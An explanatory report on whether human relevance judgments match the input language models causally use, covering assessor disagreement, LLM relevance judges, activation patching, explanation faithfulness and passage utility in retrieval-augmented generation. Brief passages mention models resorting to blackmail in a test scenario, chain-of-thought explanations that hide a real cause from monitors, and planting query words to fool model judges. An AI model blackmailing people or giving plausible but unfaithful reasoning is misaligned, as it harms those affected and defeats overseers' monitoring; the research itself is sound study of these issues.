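# Do human judgments of relevance match what AI models actually use?

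## Relevance as people judge it and input as models use it

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce more text. It answers a question by processing the input that users and software give it, which includes the question and may also include documents or notes the model wrote a moment earlier. Someone who checks the answer usually reads part of that input and makes a relevance judgment, which is a decision about whether the material bears on the question. This judgment does not establish whether the material affected the model's answer. In this report, a model makes causal use of a piece of input if changing or removing that piece, with the rest held fixed, changes the output.

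The input that people judge relevant may not be the input a model uses. A model's answer may not depend on a document that any reader would call decisive, or it may change because of a detail that no reader would notice. The two ideas also developed in separate fields. Relevance comes from information retrieval, the study of search, where people have argued about it since the 1950s. Tests of causal use come mostly from interpretability, the study of how trained models produce their outputs.

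### On the topic, or useful for the task

Saracevic (2007), who reviewed three decades of writing on relevance, describes it as a relation between information and a context with respect to some property. Topical relevance is based on aboutness, meaning that the document and query share a subject. Situational relevance, or utility, is based on how useful the information is for the reader's task or decision. A chapter that the reader already knows by heart can therefore be topically relevant but of no use.

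Most collections of relevance labels lean towards judging topic, which is easier to label. One example is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly comparison of search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. Under the definition in TREC's *Data* (2000), assessors give each document a yes-or-no label. They imagine writing a report on the topic and call a document relevant if they would use anything in it, even one sentence. UMBC's lecture slides, *Test Collections*, include a sample topic on petroleum exploration near the Falkland Islands. Any document on exploration in those waters is relevant, but documents on exploration in continental South America are not.

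Slides from NIST list "topical similarity is not utility" among the standard criticisms of relevance labels. Their response is that the labels are used to compare search systems, so a doubtful label does harm only if it changes which system scores higher. That is a fair defence of a benchmark, but it doesn't help someone who has a single answer to check.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages and a language model reads them before it answers, so the person may see only the finished answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Relevance* that retrieval should therefore aim for passages that improve the model's answer, whether or not they look relevant to people. Utility in this narrower sense is how much more accurately a given model answers with a passage than without it. It varies between models because they have learned different information.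 It also depends on the other passages present, since the same text may repeat what is in one set and supply a missing step in another. Utility also differs from causal use. A passage that misleads a model changes its output, so the model uses it, but the passage has negative utility.

### Finding out what a model used

The basic experiment is to run the model twice, changing one thing between runs, and compare the outputs. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the logic to David Hume and, in its modern form, to the philosopher David Lewis. On this view, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause does and would not have happened without it. Usually we can only guess what would have happened without the cause, but an experimenter can test this in a neural network by removing the suspected cause and running the model again.

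Experimenters can change an input by deleting, replacing or inserting words. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one pair, the first sentence described four horses pulling a carriage, and the second described the horses as scrawny. The model's explanation was that the horses might or might not be scrawny. When the experimenters inserted "joyous" before "horses", the explanation became that joyous horses are not scrawny.

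To measure the size of such an effect, Siegel and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer before the edit (P) and after it (Q), using the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over the possible answers x. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means a complete change; "joyous" scored 0.7. Counting only flipped answers is cruder because it misses an edit that moves an answer's probability from 1% to 49% but may count one that moves it from 49% to 51%.

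Experimenters can also change a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Experimenters run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite some activations with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", those activations help to carry the identity of the landmark. Both prompts are in English and about where a building stands, so the patch does not change these features.

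What a patch shows depends on its direction. Copying activations from an altered run into a normal one shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, because the behaviour breaks when they are replaced. Copying from a normal run into an altered one shows which parts are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

### Four cases, in an invented example

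Suppose an insurer's language model reads the file on a water damage claim and answers "refuse". A claims officer has to approve or reject that answer. Meanwhile, a tester edits one piece of the file at a time and reruns the model after each edit. The case and its results are invented.

| Piece of the file | Officer's judgment | Tester's edit | New output | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy clause that excludes slow leaks | Relevant | Delete the clause | "Pay" | Judged relevant and used |
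| Plumber's letter reporting a slow leak | Relevant | Swap in a letter reporting a sudden burst | "Refuse" | Judged relevant but unused |
| Claimant's postcode | Irrelevant | Swap in a postcode from another town | "Pay" | Judged irrelevant but used |
| Page numbers | Irrelevant | Delete them | "Refuse" | Neither |

The refusal happens to be correct, since the leak was slow and the policy excludes slow leaks. An officer who reads the clause and the letter will approve the refusal in good faith. But the model pays the claim when the postcode changes, and at the original postcode it refuses even when the plumber reports a sudden burst. A neighbour with a burst pipe would therefore be wrongly refused, and the clause in that file would also look like a good reason. The clause is necessary for the refusal but not sufficient, since the model pays at the other postcode with the clause still in the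 file.

If the officer decides every claim from scratch, it hardly matters to her which evidence the model actually used. It matters when she relies on the model's assessment of the evidence, which is usually why an insurer would want a model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists what people do with highlighted evidence. A person who disputes a decision points to something the model wrongly ignored. A developer checks whether the model used the wrong text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right text. Someone taking advice trusts it more or less depending on whether the highlights are where they should be. These uses all fail if the highlights show what a person would have used but the model used something else.

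### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual terms for this problem come from an earlier paper by the same pair, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). They call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because an obviously bad one would at least make the judge cautious.

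Training a system on explanations written by people can produce such explanations. The system learns to write what people would write, but nothing in that training ties the text to the cause of the prediction. The paper on social attribution illustrates this with an invented film review. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was "only disappointed that it's so short". A model wrongly classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and replacing that word with "Hawaii" flips the classification. But the component that picks the highlight has learned to imitate human highlights, so it picks "disappointed". A reader would then think the model had simply misinterpreted that word, and would not notice its prejudice about Iran.

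Readers' approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Nor is it enough that users make better decisions with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to make better decisions with it, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decides. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from a test that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same standard, and cites work on explanation methods whose output stayed the same after researchers randomised the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

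Both works treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. If the insurer's model writes that it refused because the policy excludes slow leaks, that explanation is entirely plausible but only partly faithful, because it gives one real cause and omits another, the postcode.

Attribution methods explain a model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The simplest, leave-one-out, deletes one part and records how the output changes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the change a part makes over every order in which the parts could be added. The number of combinations grows so fast that exact calculation is practical only for a few documents. Other methods use the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how strongly it draws on each earlier word. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) repeats a long-standing warning that these weights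 are unreliable guides to which evidence a model used.

Many recent models also write a chain of thought (CoT), which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. A monitor is a person or a second model that reads this reasoning, or a record of the model's actions, to detect a specified problem. Siegel and colleagues write that if explanations were faithful, overseers could scan them for racial bias or deception. This depends on the explanations actually being faithful. A monitor reading the reasoning of the insurer's model, for example, would find no mention of the postcode.

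### When removal changes nothing

A changed output is good evidence that the model used the part of the input being tested, but an unchanged output is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Mueller borrows a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one rock at a time would find that neither was a cause. The insurer's file could easily contain the same kind of redundancy. If a summary sheet repeats the exclusion of slow leaks, the tester can delete the clause, see "refuse" again, and wrongly mark the clause as unused.

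Real documents often contain such copies. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports, filings and papers for which a benchmark marks where the needed fact appears. For 19.5% of the questions in their main test sample, the same fact also appeared elsewhere, often in a sentence restating a chart. They then took questions that models had answered correctly from pages containing a copy, and hid either the marked place alone or every known copy of the fact. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct under the first masking but not the second. This effect is large, though the samples are only 25 to 32 questions per model. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of answers stayed correct when only the marked place was hidden, and 53% when every known copy was.

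That last figure also needs careful interpretation. Half the answers survived when every known copy of the fact was hidden, perhaps because the model had already learned the fact or inferred it, or because the annotation had missed a copy. Masking one region shows whether that region was necessary, and masking every copy shows whether the answer depended on the fact. Yuan and colleagues distinguish both from the question of which copy the model read, which masking can't answer even in a perfect version of the test.

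Shapley values partly solve this problem. If two passages are identical and either is enough for a correct answer, leave-one-out gives each a score of 0. The Shapley method gives full credit to whichever of the two comes first in an ordering, then averages over both orderings, so each scores ½. This even split still does not show which passage the model relied on.

Networks have their own redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that start working when an experimenter disables the usual ones, and cite a study in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. Written reasoning can also recover from deletions. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that a model often restates a deleted idea a few sentences later, so they regenerated the text repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared, then measured the effect of its absence.

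### When removal produces unnatural input

Deleting words can leave a text unlike anything the model met in training, so its reaction may have little to do with the missing words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a simple example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a word's importance is the model's confidence on the word minus its confidence on a blank marker that replaces it. The model never saw the marker while learning this task, so its confidence on the marker reflects accidents such as the random starting state of training. People take the drop in confidence to mean that the model had learned to treat the word as evidence, but the drop does not show this, even though the edit did cause it.

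They address this by including partly blanked texts in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Someone testing a finished model from outside cannot do this. Intervening on activations carries the same risk, especially when the experimenter sets them to zero. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to copy values from a run on a second, ordinary prompt.

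Unnatural edits can also hide an influence. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into models' reasoning in a test scenario where models resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning changed it much more, in some cases reducing it to zero. Testing only the handwritten sentences would have suggested that such thoughts make little difference. For the same reason, swapping a plausible letter about a sudden burst into the insurer's file is a better test than giving the model a blank page.

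## Comparing relevance labels from people and from models

The simplest way to compare human and machine relevance judgments is to have people and models label the same documents and see how often the labels match. Trained people often disagree with one another too, so the match rate needs to be compared with how often people agree with each other.

### Disagreement between trained assessors

Researchers discovered that people disagree about relevance when they first tried to test search systems. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes a test from the early 1950s in which two rival groups indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for 98 requests and judged the results. The test collapsed because the groups could not agree on which documents were relevant. Even after each group had reconsidered the other's choices,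 their rate of agreement was only 30.9%. In the later studies that Saracevic reviews, the overlap between judges is typically around 30%, although experts in laboratory conditions can reach 80% or more. Test designers have since relied on a single assessor per query, which hides the disagreement.

If labels depend this much on the assessor, a ranking of search systems might too. Voorhees (2000) tested this at NIST in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, using three independent sets of labels for 48 TREC topics (outlined in Voorhees's slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*). Voorhees ranked the competing systems many times, each with a different combination of the assessors' labels, and compared the rankings.

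Two statistics are standard in such comparisons. Cohen's kappa measures how often two parties give the same label, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two lists rank the same items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are close to 0 when there is no relationship. The correction for chance matters because most documents are irrelevant to any given query. Two people who each call a random 10% of documents relevant will agree on about 82% of all documents, but their kappa will be about 0.

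The mean tau between Voorhees's rankings of systems was 0.938, according to NIST, so two rankings typically put about 97% of pairs in the same order. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) notes that the assessors' labels matched far less well, with an overlap of only around 0.4.

The rankings were stable because changing the assessor affects every system's score in much the same way. Suppose a lenient assessor accepts eight of system A's top ten results and six of system B's, while a strict one accepts four of A's and three of B's. Both scores halve, but A still ranks higher. Averaging over dozens of topics also cancels out many of the remaining differences. The order changes only when the disagreements consistently favour one system.

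Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on 43 queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which came from the logs of the search engine Bing and had no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight academics relabelled the passages, with two assigned to each query. On a yes-or-no scale, their kappa with the original labels was only about 0.3, but the tau between system rankings was 0.88 to 0.90.

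Many of the disagreements came from different ideas of who was searching. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. Another annotator marked almost everything irrelevant, having imagined someone who already knew the conditions and wanted only the connection between them. Neither made a mistake, so more careful labelling would not have made them agree.

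This stability has exceptions. In the same experiment, systems built on large language models or trained on their output moved most in the rankings. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same labels have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. Rankings can also depend more on the assessor when the test is small. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), which covers searching across languages, a second assessor's labels gave a tau of 0.83 for Chinese but 0.65 for another language on the same measure. Only 28 topics had second labels.

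### Language models as assessors

Collecting relevance labels from people is slow and expensive, so many researchers now collect them from language models. One common tool is UMBRELA, an open toolkit that prompts a model to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, report that system rankings based on such methods regularly reach a tau above 0.9 against human-based rankings, while individual labels match human labels with a kappa of about 0.40. Models therefore agree with people much as human assessors agree with each other, modestly on labels and closely on rankings.

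The averaging probably helps here as well. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews a large comparison in which UMBRELA's labels reproduced the overall ranking of systems well but were worse for comparing systems on single topics. Closer agreement with human labels also doesn't guarantee a more accurate ranking of systems. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025), a change to the prompt increased that agreement but lowered the rank correlation.

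The main objection is that a high overall tau can hide errors about the best systems, which are the ones researchers most want to compare. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, examined entries to TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. Tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings was 0.89 overall but only 0.51 among the top 20 systems, where the two rankings ordered 24% of pairs differently. The top system under human labels ranked sixth under UMBRELA's. As *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) explains, adding more systems of widely varying quality raises tau even if the model cannot tell the best systems apart.

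Some of this fall is expected, because closely matched systems easily swap places whoever does the labelling. Evidence from other collections is mixed. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reports clearly lower correlations when errors near the top count for more, but the human and model labels there covered different queries, which could account for part of the gap. In the conversational search study, the four best systems ranked in the same order under the model's labels as under the human labels on every measure. A researcher cannot rely on the overall tau to tell whether a new system beats the current best, but the size of the problem varies between collections.

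Models may also respond to the wrong features of a passage. Alaofi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can be misled into labelling an irrelevant document as perfectly relevant. Farzi and Dietz attribute such errors to lexical overlap, where a passage contains the query's words but doesn't answer the query. Someone who wants a page to score well could exploit this by adding the query's words to it.

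Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found only a weak relationship of this kind in *LLMs as Assessors*. They took irrelevant Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked highly, and compared how well each article's words matched the query with the probability of relevance that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave it. Spearman's rank correlation, another measure of how similarly two lists are ordered, was 0.26 for one set of queries and 0.28 for another. This doesn't refute the planting result, because a correlation across existing articles doesn't show what happens to the label when someone adds words to one of them. The highly ranked articles also probably all match the query's words fairly well, which leaves little variation to detect.

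### Highlighting the relevant text

A model can label an article correctly for the wrong reason, such as a paragraph that no assessor would accept as relevant. Saha and colleagues checked for this by asking models to mark the relevant text. They used two collections from INEX, an initiative for evaluating the retrieval of parts of documents. Human assessors had highlighted "all, and only, relevant text" in the collections' Wikipedia articles. The 2009 collection has 68 judged queries and 4,858 relevant articles, and the 2010 collection has 52 queries and 5,471 articles.

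The models first gave yes-or-no labels. In a separate task, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini read six worked examples, then copied out the relevant parts of articles that people had judged relevant. The experimenters matched the copied text to the article and compared it with the human highlights, character by character. Precision is the share of the copied text that people had also highlighted, and recall is the share of the human highlights that the model copied.

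| Model | Collection | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles rejected | Highlight precision | Highlight recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2009 | 90% | 30% | 0.51–0.56 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2010 | 94% | 30% | 0.46–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2009 | 61% | 78% | 0.58–0.62 | 0.67–0.81 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2010 | 72% | 80% | 0.53–0.61 | 0.70–0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2009 | 57% | 81% | Hard cases only | Hard cases only |
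| GPT-4o-mini | 2010 | 64% | 83% | Hard cases only | Hard cases only |

The ranges cover three different sets of worked examples, and the irrelevant articles came from search systems' top 100 results. Llama accepted nearly everything, so its high score on relevant articles is weak evidence that it can judge relevance. The two OpenAI models were much better at rejecting irrelevant articles, but they also rejected 28% to 43% of the relevant ones.

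GPT-4.1-mini's highlights were closer to the human ones than Llama's, but even in its best result, the assessors had left out almost 40% of what it highlighted. Recall looks better partly because a model can raise it by highlighting more, and highlighting a whole article gives a perfect score of 1. With one set of examples, Llama highlighted more than half of the article in 81% of cases from 2009 and 70% from 2010.

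Precision was lowest where the relevant passage was a small part of a long article. This is partly because a model that highlights half an article at random will score lower when less of the article is relevant. In the 2009 collection, precision was also lower when the relevant text was in several places than when it formed one continuous passage (0.50 versus 0.62 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 0.47 versus 0.55 for Llama). Of the 4,858 articles from 2009 that people had judged relevant, GPT-4.1-mini replied that between 19 and 340 had no relevant information, depending on the examples.

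Saha and colleagues then picked out the hard cases, where neither model's precision had exceeded 0.2 with any set of examples. GPT-4o-mini averaged between 0.15 and 0.25 on these, compared with less than 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini. This comparison favors GPT-4o-mini, because they chose cases on which the other two models had done poorly. The effect of changing the examples is better evidence that models can improve. When the examples came from queries whose relevant text made up only a small share of each article, GPT-4o-mini's precision rose to 0.34 on the 2009 cases and 0.29 on the 2010 cases.

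Little information exists on how well INEX's assessors agreed with each other, so it is unclear how far these scores fall short of human performance. Two careful people might highlight different amounts of the same article. The models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

The design also does not show whether the models were "right for the right reasons", the question Saha and colleagues set out to address. The label and the highlight came from separate prompts, so the highlighted text may not be what led the model to its label. Testing this would require deleting the highlighted text, asking for the label again and seeing whether it changed.

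### How a model produces a relevance label

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, intervened on the labelling process itself, using activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 100 search queries, they took one relevant and one irrelevant passage and asked the model whether the passage answered the query. They patched activations from the run with the relevant passage into the run with the irrelevant one and measured how far the answer moved towards "yes":

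effect = (LD after patching − LD irrelevant) / (LD relevant − LD irrelevant)

LD is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the answer given for the relevant passage.

In the early layers, patches had the most effect at the words of the passage and query. In the middle layers, the words of the instruction became important. From about halfway through the network, the effect moved to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model takes in the passage and query, combines them with the instruction, and then puts the result in the requested form. They found a similar progression in two other models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

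They then disabled some of Llama's attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, by replacing their outputs with average values. Disabling the 80 most influential of the 1,024 heads reduced the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.91 to 0.47, about the level of guessing. Disabling 80 random heads left it at 0.91. The influential heads are therefore necessary for the label, but Liu and colleagues do not claim they are sufficient.

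What these heads do is less clear. Disabling the 20 most influential heads at the last position reduced the score to 0.55, while disabling the top 20 at the passage's words reduced it only to 0.90. Much of the damage may therefore come from breaking the model's ability to answer "yes" or "no" rather than its ability to compare the passage with the query. Liu and colleagues suggest that other components hold backup copies of the information about the passage, which would also explain why disabling heads at the passage's words had little effect. The patching also does not show which feature of a relevant passage leads to "yes", because the two passages differ in many ways.

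A model's activations can also contain information about relevance that its labels don't reflect. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers called linear probes to predict human relevance labels from the activations of six models. One of the models, Aya Expanse 8B, gave the top grade to 37% of passages, compared with 5.7% for human assessors. With any grade above 0 counted as relevant, its labels had a kappa of 0.24 with the human ones, while its probe reached 0.38. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B also beat those models' own labels on every version of the task, but Qwen2.5 7B's own labels were better than its probe's. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about relevance, but not that the model uses it.

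Even if a person and a model agreed on every label, that wouldn't show that the model relies on the passages labelled relevant when it answers a question. Answering is a different task from labelling, and the model can answer from other passages or from what it learned in training. The insurer's model might label the plumber's letter relevant, as the claims officer does, even though its decision doesn't depend on the letter.

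## Testing whether passages people call relevant improve a model's answers

A passage that both people and a model rate as relevant may still not improve the model's answer. Researchers test this by asking a model the same question with and without the passage, then scoring both answers. Passages that people have marked as evidence usually raise accuracy a lot. However, many of them don't improve a particular model's answers, often for reasons other than mistakes by the people who chose them.

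### Scoring one passage on one question

The utility of a passage d for a model L on a question q is

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

L(q, d) is the model's answer after reading the passage, and L(q, ∅) is its answer without one. Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so u can only be 1, 0 or −1 on a single question.

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about who owned the Millennium Falcon, a Star Wars spaceship, before Han Solo. The passage given to the model states that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game, so people would call it relevant. The model still answered "Han Solo", which scores 0. Since u is the score with the passage minus the score without it, u = 0 − 0 = 0 if this model would also have been wrong without the passage, and u = 0 − 1 = −1 if it would have been right. A model that learns the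 answer from the passage has u = 1 − 0 = 1, while a model that already knew it has u = 1 − 1 = 0, however clear the passage is.

A utility of 0 is therefore hard to interpret. The passage may be useless, or the model may have misread it, not needed it, or used it to replace one wrong answer with another. The formula also scores passages one at a time, so if an answer depends on facts in two different passages, each may score 0 alone. And the result depends on how the tester defines a correct answer. Cuconasu and colleagues check whether the output contains one of the expected phrases, so "Roosevelt" counts as wrong if the dataset expects "President Roosevelt".

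### Human gold passages against passages that worked

*LLM-Specific Utility* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. For each question, the researchers pooled the gold passages, which annotators had marked as evidence for the answer, with the top 20 results from a search system. They showed the model each passage alone, kept those with a utility of 1, and then gave the model the kept passages together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

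| Model | No passage | Top 20 retrieved | Human gold | Human gold that worked | Gold or retrieved that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2 | 58.1 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.7 | 58.4 | 67.3 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.4 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.5 | 64.1 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 82.2 |

Gold passages, which people had judged relevant, raised the share of questions the models answered correctly by 34 to 43 percentage points compared with using no passages, and by 9 to 12 points compared with using the top 20 search results. On factual questions from MS MARCO, which come from Bing's search logs, the advantage over search results was 20 to 25 points. The advantage was small only on TriviaQA, at 2.4 points or less, and the models mostly answered those trivia questions correctly anyway.

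Each model did even better with the passages that had been useful to it. Qwen3 8B's score rose 11.3 points, from 67.3% to 78.6%. Zhang and colleagues also found that only about half of the human gold passages in Natural Questions and MS MARCO were useful to a given model. They conclude that human-annotated passages are not optimal for language models and that retrieval should be tailored to each model.

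### Where the gap comes from

The overlap is low partly by definition, because no passage can have positive utility on a question that the model already answers correctly. Without any passage, the four models answered 25% to 36% of Natural Questions correctly. If gold passages are spread evenly across the questions, at most 64% to 75% of them could count as useful. The definition then accounts for 25 to 36 of the roughly 50 percentage points missing from the overlap, or between half and three-quarters of the shortfall. On MS MARCO, where the models answered 17% to 21% of the questions correctly without a passage, it accounts for 35% to 42% of the shortfall.

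Part of Qwen3 8B's 11.3-point gap in accuracy may come from questions it could answer unaided. For these questions, the set of useful passages is empty, so the model answers correctly from memory. When given passages, it sometimes abandons a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the damage from human gold passages as slight. Their figures imply that Qwen3 8B kept about 86% of its correct answers after reading the top 20 search results. If gold passages do no more damage than that, removing them for these questions gains at most 3.4 points.

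The remaining 7.9 points or more, about 70% of the gap, come from questions that the model could not answer alone. Here the experimenters kept a passage only because it had already produced the right answer. This selection contributes in two ways:

- Dropping the gold passages that failed raised the score by 6.7 points without adding any text. At most 3.4 of these points come from questions the model already knew, which leaves at least 3.3. A question with a single gold passage can't contribute to this remainder, because dropping a passage that failed only exchanges one wrong answer for another. The gain must come from questions where one gold passage worked alone but the full set did not. Natural Questions has about three gold passages per question. MS MARCO has 1.1, and there the same filtering added only 0.6 to 2.7 points across the four models.
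- Adding retrieved passages that worked raised the score by another 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues inspected useful passages that lacked a human label and found that most really did help to answer the question. They suspect that the annotators never saw them. These passages expose gaps in the labels, but they don't show that people and models disagree about what is relevant.

The 78.6% is therefore close to the share of questions that Qwen3 8B gets right in at least one of twenty-odd attempts. Repeated attempts produce some successes by luck. If each passage had a 5% chance of leading to the right answer, at least one of 20 passages would succeed 64% of the time. The true rate of lucky answers is unknown, but the full gap reflects what the model needs only if that rate is zero.

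A working search system doesn't have the correct answers, so it can't select passages this way. Zhang and colleagues also had the models choose useful passages without seeing the correct answers. On the questions in the Natural Questions dataset that Qwen3 8B could not answer without passages, its accuracy was 49.8% with the passages it chose from the full list and 49.3% with all 20. The researchers told the models to choose passages that were both helpful and new to them. But when no passage was useful, Qwen3 8B chose none in fewer than 1% of cases when it saw the whole list, and in 9% when it judged each passage separately. Asking a model which passages it needs therefore can't replace testing whether they improve its answers. Qwen3 8B's attention weights were a worse guide, and ranked the passages less accurately than the search system had.

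### Passages chosen for one model and read by another

If a passage's usefulness depends on the model, passages that help one model should help another less. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving each model the passage sets made for other models. Each model did best with its own set, next best with the human gold passages, and worst with a set made for a different model. The Qwen3 models' performance dropped more with Llama's passages than with each other's.

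Some of this loss also follows from how each model's set is defined. Without any passages, Llama 3.1 8B could answer 36.2% of Natural Questions and Qwen3 8B only 24.7%, so there were at least 11.5% of the questions that Llama could answer and Qwen could not. Llama's set is empty for all of these, so Qwen gets no passages when it borrows that set. The human gold set always contains at least one passage, so it would beat a borrowed set even if both models could use every passage equally well.

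A further experiment supports this explanation. When the models chose passages by reading them, without using the correct answer, one model's selections also worked well for other models. Llama answered better with passages chosen by Qwen3 14B or 32B than with its own choices. The larger models seem to have been better than Llama at judging which passages would help it.

Zhang and colleagues do have evidence that models find some gold passages harder to use than others. They measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model:

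PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

The sum runs over the N words or word fragments in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each one after reading those before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. Gold passages that helped a model had lower perplexity for that model than gold passages that did not, most clearly on Natural Questions. The difference held even between passages with similar meaning and comparable evidence.

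They take this as a sign that models get more from text they can process easily, and people labeling a passage can't tell how easily a model will process it. This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation. Passages about famous subjects are also less surprising to a model, and a model that has partly memorized an answer may need only a little help to produce it. Rewriting the same facts in more and less predictable wording, then measuring utility again, would separate the two explanations.

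### Labels for evidence instead of topic

In 2024, Alireza Salemi and Hamed Zamani introduced eRAG, a method that scores retrieved documents by their effect on what the model generates rather than by their topical relevance. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that eRAG's scores matched the performance of the whole system more closely than conventional relevance labels did. Some advantage is to be expected, because eRAG's scores come from the same kind of output they are meant to predict.

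Ghosh and colleagues studied a label that doesn't require running the answering model. They call a passage answer-supporting if it has evidence that contributes directly to an answer, rather than only discussing the subject. One model broke each passage into separate claims, and GPT-4.1 then graded the passage from 0 to 3, with 2 or higher counting as a pass. They graded only passages that people had already labeled relevant. The pass rate was 63.4% in the SciFact collection, 43.4% in TREC-COVID and 18.6% in NFCorpus. By this measure, most of the relevant passages in TREC-COVID and NFCorpus were on topic but gave little help with the answer.

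Removing the passages that failed changed the ranking of search systems on all five collections in the study, and changed the top-ranked system on four. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.38 to 0.75. But deleting enough labels of any kind will change a ranking, so Ghosh and colleagues also deleted the same number of labels at random, 100,000 times. TREC-COVID was the only collection where the answer-support labels changed the ranking more than random deletion usually did (p = 0.024). With five collections tested, there is about a 12% chance that at least one would reach that level by luck.

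Another reason to believe the TREC-COVID result is that the passages that failed the new test had raised some search systems' scores much more than others. They accounted for 47.5% of Contriever's original score but only 13.6% of SPLADE-v3's. On the other collections, this share differed between systems by at most 7.1 percentage points. Disagreements between human assessors similarly change a ranking mainly when they favour particular systems.

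Ghosh and colleagues found little consistent benefit from labeling passages by answer support, even though a label closer to what the model needs should produce better answers. Training search systems on answer support did not reliably improve the systems. Choosing between systems by answer support led to better answers on new topics under one set of instructions to the answering model, but not under another. A system's score on answer support also did not reliably predict the quality of answers on new topics.

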